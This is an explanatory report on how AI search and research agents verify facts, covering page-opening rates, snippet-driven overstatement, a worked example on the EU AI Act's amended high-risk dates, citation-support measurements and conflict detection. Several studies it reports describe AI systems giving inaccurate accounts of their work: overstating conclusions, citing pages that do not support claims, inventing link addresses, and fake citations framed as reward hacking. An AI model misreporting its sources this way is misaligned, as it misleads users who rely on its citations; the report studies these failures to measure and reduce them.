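| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (1%) | 51% |
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (74%) | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2%) | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | unknown | 93% |

On the other three sets, too, every system overstated at least 22% of its conclusions. In 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from snippets, whose median length was 585 characters, about 90 words.

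The open rates for the two Claude models are not comparable with Luna's. Each Anthropic search result includes encrypted content that the model can use but outside researchers can't read. The 34 pages that Sonnet 5 opened are only the ones it fetched in full with a separate tool. It may have read much more through search, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. Google's system doesn't show any of its browsing steps.

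QUEST, an open research agent, opened 74% of the pages it cited, but a second model read each page and gave QUEST only selected evidence and a short summary, both tailored to the goal QUEST had stated for that visit. That model could easily leave out a limitation that QUEST wasn't looking for.

The shares of overstated conclusions are probably somewhat too high. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one of them agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more. The two people gave the same score to 58% of the conclusions and scores within one point of each other to 96%. GPT-5 comes from the same company as the two systems that did best, though judges from Google and Anthropic ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order.

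### What changes when the model has the full text

The seven systems differ in too many ways for the table to show whether reading pages prevents exaggeration, so Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again. In some runs, they switched off web search and supplied the full text of the pages cited in the model's first report. In some runs, they told the models to give the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid merging separate findings into a stronger one, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warranted it. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

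| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The documents alone helped modestly. The instructions alone barely helped Luna but helped Sonnet 5 considerably. Together, they helped more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a model can report a limitation only if it has seen the passage that contains it. In one case, Luna compared two AI papers from its search results and concluded that one method "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which got a 4. With the full papers, it noted that the models had been tested differently, so the benchmark scores didn't settle which method was better, and this answer got a 1.

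The instructions closely match what the judge rewards, so part of the combined gain may come from more cautious wording. A second test is less open to this objection. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their original reports, and GPT-5 graded them against expert-written criteria. Revising without sources raised the scores by 0.4 and 1.1 points, while revising with the full documents raised them by 4.1 and 9.7. Using only the evidence the two scoring agents had collected worked at least as well, with gains of 4.4 and 12.0 points, and took a tenth to a fifth as much text. Extracts can apparently be enough if an agent has first read the whole page and looked for evidence on both sides.

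Walters and colleagues tested single facts, such as who holds a job or which team a player is on, by giving seven model configurations the same ten search results for each fact. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 76.0% of searches ended without the model opening a page. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Among the open-weight models, the gap was much wider for sports, at 20.2% compared with 2.1%.

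That comparison doesn't prove that opening the page made the difference, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. But the researchers also put the right Wikipedia page directly into the prompt for 50 sports claims. When Gemma-4-31b had to search, it accepted 14 of the 50 outdated claims, and it didn't open a page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The smaller qwen3-8b still made 8 errors with the page, down from 16 in 49.

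Snippets are often enough. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches with OpenAI's search tool, compared with 10% in the controlled setup, yet it was no less accurate on plain questions (93.5%, compared with 91.8%). OpenAI's tool returned about 23 results per search instead of ten, which may have made up for the unread pages.

Better search results don't guarantee that an agent will open the right page. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results for two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. The models opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the passage itself in the prompt raised accuracy by a further 35 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 18 for Nemotron. Even with the passage in its prompt, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and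 returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. The test had only about 25 questions per model, and in half of the runs the conversation already contained a wrong answer.

### Snippets as a guide to what to open

Opening every result would be a poor remedy. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving an agent access to pages. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages, an agent that chose which pages to open got 34.7% right. When the same keyword search returned every result in full, the agent got 13.6% right and used about twice as many tokens.

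To choose well, an agent needs to know what each page is likely to contain. The researchers' own system, Sieve, shows the agent each result's title, section headings and a snippet of at most 25 words chosen to match the query. When they removed the snippets and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points across three sets of questions. Without the snippets, the agent made more calls but didn't recover the lost accuracy. A heading such as "Fees and charges" gives a section's topic, but a few words from the section can show whether it mentions the $3 fee.

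Sieve then fetches one section instead of the whole page. The full system was more accurate than the best conventional one on all three sets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens. But much of its advantage came from precise search queries that filtered the results first. Without that filter, fetching sections instead of whole pages lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.4 points with two of the three ranking methods, and raised it slightly with the third. Wang and colleagues warn that a single section can lack important context, and recommend that agents always be able to open the full page. For a date, the missing context might be a note at the top of the page that an amendment has replaced the section.

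Snippets also leave less room for full pages. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that snippets filled 66% to 85% of the agents' context, the text a model can draw on as it works, while opened pages filled only 2% to 16%. The study recommends removing duplicate snippets and dropping old ones once the agent has used their evidence.

### When a page fails to load or loads only in part

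Anthropic lists several reasons its fetch tool may fail to open a page, including a site that returns an error, too many requests, and a file that is neither text nor PDF. The tool reports these failures inside a response with the status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only that code would record the page as opened.

A fetch can also succeed but return almost nothing useful. Anthropic's tool can't read content that a page builds with JavaScript. A tester's notes, *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, describe a long tutorial that came back as a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. On another attempt, a 5,000-token limit cut the text off among the navigation links, before the tutorial began.

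Outright refusals of access seem uncommon for some kinds of source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge rechecked 6,852 citations and couldn't verify 2.7% of them. In about a quarter of those cases, its reasoning mentioned blocked access, such as a publisher's refusal, a cookie notice or a page that wouldn't load. The true share could be higher, since the judge may not have mentioned every failure. Medical citations were a particular problem because many articles were behind paywalls.

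*AX is the New AEO* (2026), a study of how agents use business websites, found that when agents reached a dead end on a site, they still answered about 99% of the time, relying on other sources rather than memory. On sites that were easy for agents to use, 78% of the finished answer came from the business's own pages and 12% from web search, compared with 58% and 25% on other sites. An answer from elsewhere may be correct, but the user can't tell that the agent tried the company's page and failed.

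An agent should record whether it received all of a page, part of it or none. It can check by looking for the snippet's words in the fetched text. If they are missing, the tool may have returned the wrong part of the page, or the publisher may have changed the page since the search engine copied it. If the text stops at a token limit, the agent can raise the limit or search within the page. If it still can't open the page, it can look for an archived copy or, failing that, tell the user that it saw only an extract.

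### A rule for when to open

Opening a page costs tokens and time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors:

```
open the page if:

(chance of error from the snippet − chance of error after opening)
    × cost of an error  >  cost of opening
```

Suppose an answer from the snippet is wrong 20% of the time and opening the page cuts this by 15 percentage points, to 5%. Opening the page is then worthwhile if it costs less than 15% of what an error would cost. If a driver who gets the wrong start date for Aldermere's fee could face a $30 fine, opening the page is worth up to $4.50. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading an average web page of 2,500 tokens costs just over a cent and reading a research paper of 125,000 tokens costs about 63 cents, both well below $4.50.

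Opening a page has less benefit if fetches often fail. If one in four returned nothing, opening would prevent errors in about 11% of cases instead of 15%, and the limit would fall to about $3.40. The benefit also shrinks with each further page. If a second page cut the chance of error only from 5% to 4%, opening it would be worth at most 30 cents, which would cover the cost of the web page but not the research paper.

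Real differences may be smaller than in this example. Walters and colleagues found that answers from snippets were wrong about 5 percentage points more often than answers citing an opened page. If opening the page accounted for that whole gap, it would still be worth $1.50 to the driver. For sports facts in the open-weight models, the gap was 18 points.

An agent can't simply use its own confidence as the chance of error, since the models that Shah and Ozgur tested stayed confident when a false article had misled them. A developer can instead run a sample of questions with known answers, with fetching switched on and then off, and compare the error rates for each type of question. Until those figures exist, it is reasonable to have the agent open a page for any of these:

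- dates, because a snippet often doesn't show whether a day is that of a proposal, a vote or the start of a rule
- figures, because the year, unit or definition may be in a heading or an earlier paragraph
- quotations, because the agent needs the exact words, the speaker, and any sentence that changes their meaning
- legal status, because a later amendment or ruling may have changed it, and here the page to open is usually the official text
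- who currently holds a job or plays for a team, because old pages describe former holders in the present tense

The agent can usually answer without opening a page when a stable fact, such as a country's capital, appears explicitly in several snippets and a mistake would do the user little harm.

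## Finding and reading the official document

An agent should usually open the official document to verify a legal date, a court ruling or a company's revenue. But official documents can also be out of date, and the sentence the agent needs may be deep in a long text or in a separate document that amends the first.

### Five steps

1. Identify who had the authority to settle the fact. Aldermere's council sets the town's parking fee, so the company that runs the parking machines can't settle when it rose.
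2. Find that body's own record. Newspapers and law firms often give a document's number or formal title, which makes a better search query than the user's question.
3. Confirm which version it is. The same body may have published a proposal, a draft, a final text and an updated text under nearly the same title.
4. Read the operative passage, the part that makes the decision or reports the finding, along with its exceptions and definitions.
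5. Look for later amendments, corrections or appeals. The body often publishes these separately and leaves the original as it was.

The last step is easy to skip, because a document can't mention a change that came after it.

The right document depends on the kind of fact:

| Fact | Document that usually settles it | Usual trap |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The official text together with all later amendments | The original stays online with its old dates |
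| Court decision | The court's own judgment or order | A higher court may have reversed it, or the passage may come from a dissenting judge |
| Company figure | The annual report or a filing with the regulator | The financial year may not match the calendar year, and a later filing may restate the figure |
| Scientific result | The full paper, with any correction or retraction | The abstract may leave out conditions, and a preprint may differ from the published version |
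| Product release | The maker's release notes or dated announcement | The announcement may come months before customers can use the product |
| Death | A statement from the family, a hospital or the authorities | Hoaxes, and articles that give the day of the announcement as the day of death |
| Appointment | The decision or filing of the body that made the appointment | The person may start weeks after the announcement |

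Death certificates are rarely online, so the agent often has to rely on a news report that names the person or organization that confirmed the death.

### A worked example: high-risk AI in the EU

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets some of its heaviest duties for two groups of "high-risk" AI systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants. The second covers AI in products, such as elevators, toys and medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Suppose a user asks in December 2026 when the duties for high-risk systems apply.

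A search brings up several answers. GFMD's *Official Documents* lists the Act as "Regulation in Force" and gives August 2, 2026. ai-act-law.eu gives the same date "with some exceptions". It cites Article 133 for the exceptions, but the Act ends at Article 113. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, gives December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Counting pages wouldn't show which date is right, because the pages with the 2026 date may all repeat the original Act.

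The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass EU laws together, so they had the authority to set these dates. The European Commission writes the proposals but can't pass them alone. The Official Journal is the record of what Parliament and the Council passed, and the EU publishes it on its legal site, EUR-Lex.

The Official Journal published the original Act on July 12, 2024. Article 113, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, sets August 2, 2026 as the general date, with exceptions. One exception gives Annex I systems until August 2, 2027, so the August 2026 date never applied to elevators or medical devices.

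An agent might also find an earlier official copy, the Council of the European Union's pre-publication text, which has only a placeholder for the general date, "24 months from the date of entry into force". The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, so an agent that added 24 months would answer August 1, 2026, which is a day too early.

EUR-Lex still marks the original Act as "In force". The label is correct, because the Act remains law, but it doesn't mean that every date in the 2024 text still holds. The new dates are in a separate document, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending act replaces parts of the original, including the high-risk dates in Article 113:

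| Systems | Example | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | Software that screens job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex I | An AI safety component in an elevator | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

An agent could open the amending act and still choose a wrong date. The act begins with 47 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law. The first describes the old timetable, under which all the rules would apply by August 2, 2027. Recital 40 gives both the new dates and an old one, August 2, 2026. The provision that changes the law is point 40 of Article 1, near the end of a very long text, so a fetch with a low token limit might return only recitals. An agent can reach the provision faster by searching the page for "Article 113", as long as it continues past the recital to the article.

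The updated Article 113 is also easy to misread. *Article 113*, a page on an independent site that merges the amendment into the original, still begins with August 2, 2026 as the general date, because the amendment changed only the exceptions. A snippet that stopped at the word "However" would omit those exceptions, so an agent relying on it would give the old answer even though the page is up to date.

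The amending act also has several dates of its own:

```
June 16, 2026      Parliament approves the text
June 29, 2026      the Council approves it
July 8, 2026       the two presidents sign it
July 24, 2026      the Official Journal publishes it
July 27, 2026      it enters into force
December 2, 2027   duties begin for Annex III systems
August 2, 2028     duties begin for Annex I systems
```

If the user had asked when the EU postponed the duties, June 29 and July 27 would both have been reasonable answers. Because the act entered into force only six days before the first of the old deadlines, many pages from early July 2026 gave a date that was no longer correct by the end of the month.

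The exceptions can matter as much as the dates. The duties generally don't cover a system that was on the market before the date for its group, unless its design changes significantly afterward. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell more copies of the same design in 2028 without meeting the duties. Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

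The amending act moved machinery to a part of Annex I whose products are mostly exempt from the AI Act's own requirements. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. An AI safety component in a factory press has the same deadline as one in an elevator, but under a different law.

August 2, 2026 is still the right answer for when the Act's transparency duties generally start to apply, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* by the law firm Steptoe. The main exception gave providers that already had AI image, audio, video or text generators on the market until December 2, 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

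Finally, the agent has to check for changes after July 2026. The easiest official text to check is a consolidated version, which merges a law with its amendments. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* quotes one dated July 27, 2026, the day the amending act entered into force. The agent should look for a newer version and for any amending act that EUR-Lex hasn't merged yet.

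Consolidated versions open with a notice that they have no legal effect, so the agent should confirm the date in the amending act. The date on a consolidated version can also mislead. One Swedish version, the European Union's *Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is dated July 12, 2024 but includes a correction from October 9, 2025.

### When the official document doesn't settle the question

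The 2024 text of the AI Act has been superseded, and the amending act that replaced its dates is hard to read because it consists largely of instructions to replace one passage with another. A good secondary source can show the resulting text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks additions to the Act in green and deletions in red. But if an agent's fetch tool returns plain text, the colors disappear, and the old and new dates may appear side by side with nothing to tell them apart.

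Some official documents record a plan instead of an outcome. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* is a proposal from November 19, 2025, with almost the same title as the final law. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for Annex III systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were ready, and those for Annex I systems twelve months after. December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 were only the latest possible start dates.

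CMS, a law firm, called this the "final" version, but Parliament and the Council later dropped the condition and made both dates fixed. An agent that relied on the page would find the right dates but might wrongly warn that the duties could start sooner. Under the proposal, for example, hiring software would have had to comply in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027.

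News reports can help by showing what stage a document has reached. When negotiators agreed on the fixed dates, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the deal "has still to be formally ratified". An agent that read this would know to look for a later document. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), released the day the final act was published, gives the act's number and full title. The agent could use these to find the act on EUR-Lex.

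An official text can also contain mistakes. The Council of the European Union prepared corrections for obvious errors in nine language versions of the AI Act, including French, German and Spanish. The October 2025 correction to the Swedish version changed the definition of "provider", which helps determine which companies have to meet the Act's duties. An agent working from a translation can compare a doubtful passage with another language version.

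Recital 40 of the amending act is imprecise too. It gives August 2, 2026 as the initial date for all the high-risk duties, although Annex I systems originally had until August 2027. FPF's article repeats the single date, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a postponement "from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028", and the earlier of those dates matches the original Article 113. When a recital and an article disagree about a date, the agent should use the article, since recitals explain the rules but don't set them.

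Companies sometimes restate figures they have already published, as Enron did, so the agent has to work out whether the user wants the original figure or the corrected one. A news report about the restatement can help because it often gives both figures and the reason for the change.

A current, final document can still be skewed by its publisher's self-interest. If a company claims its product is safe, for example, an inspection report or a court's findings could include failures that the company left out.

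### Official documents that agents can't read

Older court rulings and council minutes are often scans, which are pictures of pages with no selectable text. Software can turn these into text, but one misread digit could change 2028 to 2023. The agent should compare an important date with another mention of it in the document or look at the image of the page.

Many scientific papers are behind paywalls. The abstract is usually free, but it may omit the conditions under which a result holds. A free preprint can supply them, though the researchers may have changed their numbers before publication. The agent can compare the preprint's main numbers with those in the published abstract. If they differ, the preprint is probably out of date.

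When a site blocks automated readers, the agent shouldn't disguise itself to get in. It can often find the same document elsewhere. For example, Eduverse got its text of the AI Act from the EU's Publications Office through an API, an interface for programs. The Austrian parliament's website has a copy of the Commission's proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, reproduces the Official Journal text of the amending act in *AI Act Documents*.

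An accurate copy can still be out of date. For example, Prighter's reprint of Article 113 follows the 2024 text, so its dates for the high-risk rules are no longer correct. Before relying on a copy, the agent should check which version it reproduces. If the agent can't reach the original, it should also compare the key sentence with a second copy.

Even a page that loads properly can look like the wrong one. On EUR-Lex, the text of the amending act begins with a line from the site's menu, "Choose the experimental features you want to try". If a tool used that first line as the title, the agent couldn't tell from the title that the page was a law. The agent can better recognize the act by its document number, 32026R1744, which appears a few lines below.

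### Official pages compared with the open web

For many everyday facts, such as the price of a subscription, the official source is a company's website. *AX is the New AEO*, the September 2026 study of how agents use these sites, compared 528 businesses whose sites were easy for agents to read with 528 whose sites were hard. The researchers matched the two groups on web traffic, mentions on other sites, and how much information AI models already had about the businesses. Four agents then answered questions about each business's prices, features and setup, in almost 38,000 runs.

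On the easy sites, 78% of the answer came from the business's own pages, compared with 58% on the hard ones. The agents averaged 2.2 web searches per run for the easy sites and 3.4 for the hard ones. Only 7–10% of the answer came from memory in both groups. The hard sites also blocked the agents about twice as often.

All four authors work for ora, and they disclose that the company built the rating system that divided the sites into easy and hard. Their conclusion that making a site easier for agents to read is "the strongest lever a business has" could benefit ora, since it rates sites on this. The drop is easy to believe, because an agent can't use text it can't read. Its size is less certain, because the researchers didn't match the businesses on how much they publish, and some of the hard sites may have published less.

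The study also includes the closest available test of whether official pages make answers more accurate, comparing answers from the same agent to the same type of question about the same business. Answers that used only the business's own pages got 48.3% of the requested facts right, compared with 34.3% for the other answers. They differed mainly in omissions. Answers that used only the business's pages left out 29% of the facts and got 4% wrong, while the others left out 45% and got 6% wrong.

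The advantage was largest for prices, where accuracy was 60.4% compared with 36.9%. It almost disappeared for setup instructions, at 23.9% compared with 23.5%. These instructions were usually in technical documentation, but the agents tended to open the official website's marketing pages instead.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the overall gain. The researchers took the correct answers from the businesses' own websites, which favored answers from those sites because even a repeated mistake counted as right. The agents also chose which pages to read, and they may have gone elsewhere mainly when the official site lacked the fact. Finally, the second group includes answers that combined the official site with other sources, so it doesn't show how accurate answers from the open web alone would be.

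The gain also varied greatly between agents. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, got 48.3% of the facts right from official pages alone and 10.0% otherwise. It read less than 2,000 characters per run, about a page of text. The agent eve, running GPT-5.4, read more than 60,000 characters per run and scored 46.1% from official pages and 48.4% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that reads widely may be able to find most facts on other sites.

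The study also found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups of businesses. Agents got 51.7% of the facts right for the easy sites and 49.8% for the hard ones. The researchers could check accuracy for only 131 of the businesses, so they might have missed a modest effect.

A better experiment would randomly assign some agents to official documents and others to the open web, then grade both against an independent set of answers. It should include documents that later ones have replaced. An agent limited to the 2024 text of the AI Act would have an official source for its answer but still get the high-risk dates wrong.

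## Reporting the answer and citing the page that supports it

An agent can find the right date and still spoil the answer, either by leaving out what happened on that date or by citing a page that doesn't contain it. A sound report gives the claim, the kind of date, the page the agent read, and any conflict it couldn't resolve. Here are a poor and a good answer to the question of when Aldermere raised its parking fee:

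```
Poor:  Aldermere raised its parking fee to $3 an hour on
       March 9, 2026 (Aldermere Courier).

Good:  Drivers in Aldermere have paid $3 an hour since July 1,
       2026. The council voted for the increase on March 3
       (council resolution, section 2). A motoring blog gives
       June 1, the start date in an earlier committee draft
       (committee report, item 4).
```

The poor answer uses the day the Courier corrected its article. The good one starts with the date most drivers need and explains the June date, which some readers will have seen elsewhere. If the agent couldn't open the resolution, it should say so: "The Courier gives July 1 and a motoring blog gives June 1. I could not open the council's resolution to check."

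Each citation should be next to the claim it supports. In the answers that Amani and colleagues examined, the citation right after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the agent had cited or retrieved. For ChatGPT, unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation right beside them.

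A citation should also point to the exact passage, such as Article 113 instead of the whole AI Act. Lawyers need the same precision when they cite long judgments. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tells a model to reject a legal citation if the cited page doesn't support the specific claim, even if the case is on the right topic. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal reports, checks whether each cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it applies to the claim.

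### Links that work but don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations meet this standard. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 models web search and a set of 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences and matched them with their citations. Each pair then went through three tests:

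1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence?

A language model judged the second and third tests. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
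| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is right.

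A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain, so not all failed claims were false. When a sentence had no citation, the program assigned it the next citation in the passage, so a true sentence from another source could fail. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand while adjusting the judge, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

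The judge may also have seen only part of each page. For the topic test, the researchers cut the page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. They mention no cut for the fact check, but in their outline of the program, both tests receive the same page text, so it is unclear whether the cut applied there too. If it did, a correct claim based on the end of a long law would have failed.

The sample was also probably smaller than 130 questions per model. The percentages of questions that produced a valid cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%, which are impossible with 130 questions but match 25 and 29 out of 30.

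### More reading or more claims

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The share of claims that passed the fact check fell sharply for GPT-5.4 and less so for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

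The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which having more sources makes it harder for a model to keep their facts apart. But a longer search can also lead to a longer report with more claims. The researchers don't give the number of claims at each depth. If every claim went through all three tests, GPT-5.4's percentages fit as few as 14 claims at two calls but require at least 120 at 150 calls. If those were the actual numbers, its supported claims rose from 11 to 20 and its unsupported ones from 3 to 100.

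Claude's first and last results could be based on as few as 5 and 19 claims, so the difference between them could be due to chance, although its score fell at nearly every step. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to be due to chance. An experiment would have to ask for the same number of claims at every depth to show whether reading more or writing more caused that drop. Until then, developers have better reason to limit the number of claims in a report than the number of pages an agent reads, since Singha Roy and colleagues found that full documents modestly reduced overstatement.

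Careful writers also fail strict checks. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that 5 of the 15 claims in its first draft failed, although the author had read the sources. One claim contradicted its source and four were broader than the evidence. The author had set up a program that blocked publication until every number had an exact quotation from its source.

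When an agent reads a page, it can save the sentence that contains the date. Before the agent answers, a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the fetched text. A person or another model still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

Checking whether a page supports a claim is more useful if the result isn't just pass or fail. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation system in which a checker reads the cited pages, searches further if necessary, and reports what the evidence supports and to what extent. An agent can use that information to narrow a claim instead of deleting it.

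### Invented and dead links

Some of the links cited in AI-written reports are dead. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in existing reports from ten models and research agents. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine and counted it as stale if the archive had a copy of the page, and as invented if it didn't.

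Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. The deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invention, at 13.3% of 11,309 links. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5%, and another 6.6% of its links were stale. For four other OpenAI models, every dead link was classified as invented, which suggests that the models wrote those addresses without retrieving the pages.

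The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as dead if it blocked their program. But gaps in the archive can raise the rates, since a real page that the archive never copied counts as invented. When Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to donated conversations and newer models, they classified only 1% to 2% of links as invented. Some of those links had come from search results, and a search engine is unlikely to return an address that never existed, so a few of the "invented" pages were probably real.

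Rao and colleagues also built a checking tool, urlhealth, and let three models use it to correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as dead fell below 1% for all three:

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. The researchers opened 600 such links from their earlier tests in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applied here, about 1% to 3% of all the links in the corrected answers would still be dead.

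A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. A developer can avoid this by having the program, rather than the model, remove any link that doesn't appear in the agent's record of searches and opened pages.

References without a link are harder to check automatically. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a program that looked for each cited work agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, and it couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases. The study counted a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated. It counted a real paper with the wrong year as real, but in a report about dates, the wrong year would still be a serious error.

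### Tracing errors in a team of agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One searches and summarizes pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A date can lose its source or its meaning each time one agent passes it to the next.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in the final report back to the agent that introduced them. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types. The examples here are from Aldermere:

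| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give July 1, but the agent writes June 1 |
| Reliance on uncited material | The agent repeats July 1 from a note that has no source |
| Missing citation | The note cites the resolution, but the agent leaves the citation out |
| Incomplete citation | The agent takes the vote from the minutes and the start date from the resolution, but cites only the minutes |

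One study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. The labels from the study's evaluation method matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in the final report. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations. But when the researchers sampled each agent's work separately, the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences and the note-writing agent in 70.8%. This is partly because many faulty notes never reached the report. The method for attributing errors also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error, so if both agents made a mistake about the same sentence,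 it counts only the orchestrator's.

Agents did best when they worked with one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty in 3.8% of cases, compared with 62.0% for its summaries of several pages. The researchers therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of that gain may be due to chance, but both changes are easy to make. The developer could also require every agent to pass on each date with the exact sentence that states it and the address of the page.

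Even a perfect citation shows only that a page contains the claim, not that the page is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the full chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability.

### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

An answer can have a valid citation for every claim and still hide the fact that other pages disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to detect this. A language model splits the answer into single claims and compares each one with every retrieved document, labeling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

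```
count score = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of
              contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)
```

Suppose an answer makes two claims, that Aldermere's fee is $3 and that it started on July 1. All three retrieved pages support the amount. The council's page and the Courier support the date, but a blog contradicts it. One of the two claims is in conflict, so the count score is 1/2. The ratio score is the average of 0 and 1/3, or 1/6.

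Suppose the answer had stated the disagreement in one sentence: "The council gives July 1, but a blog gives June 1." A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so all three pages would support this sentence and there would be no conflict.

Gemini 3.5 Flash identified conflicts well, with an F1 score of 0.94 on 2,293 test items. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and found that the test's label was wrong in 28 of them.

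They then had three models write short reports on 100 controversial subjects, using documents that disagreed. About half of the claims were in conflict, and instructions to acknowledge disagreement hardly changed that share. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it was 51.3% with an ordinary prompt and 50.2% with detailed rules about hedging and naming sources. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

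These results don't prove that the instructions failed, because the method can penalize the kind of sentence that a careful agent should write. If it splits "the council gives July 1, but a blog gives June 1" into two claims, it can count each one as in conflict, even though the answer reports both dates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

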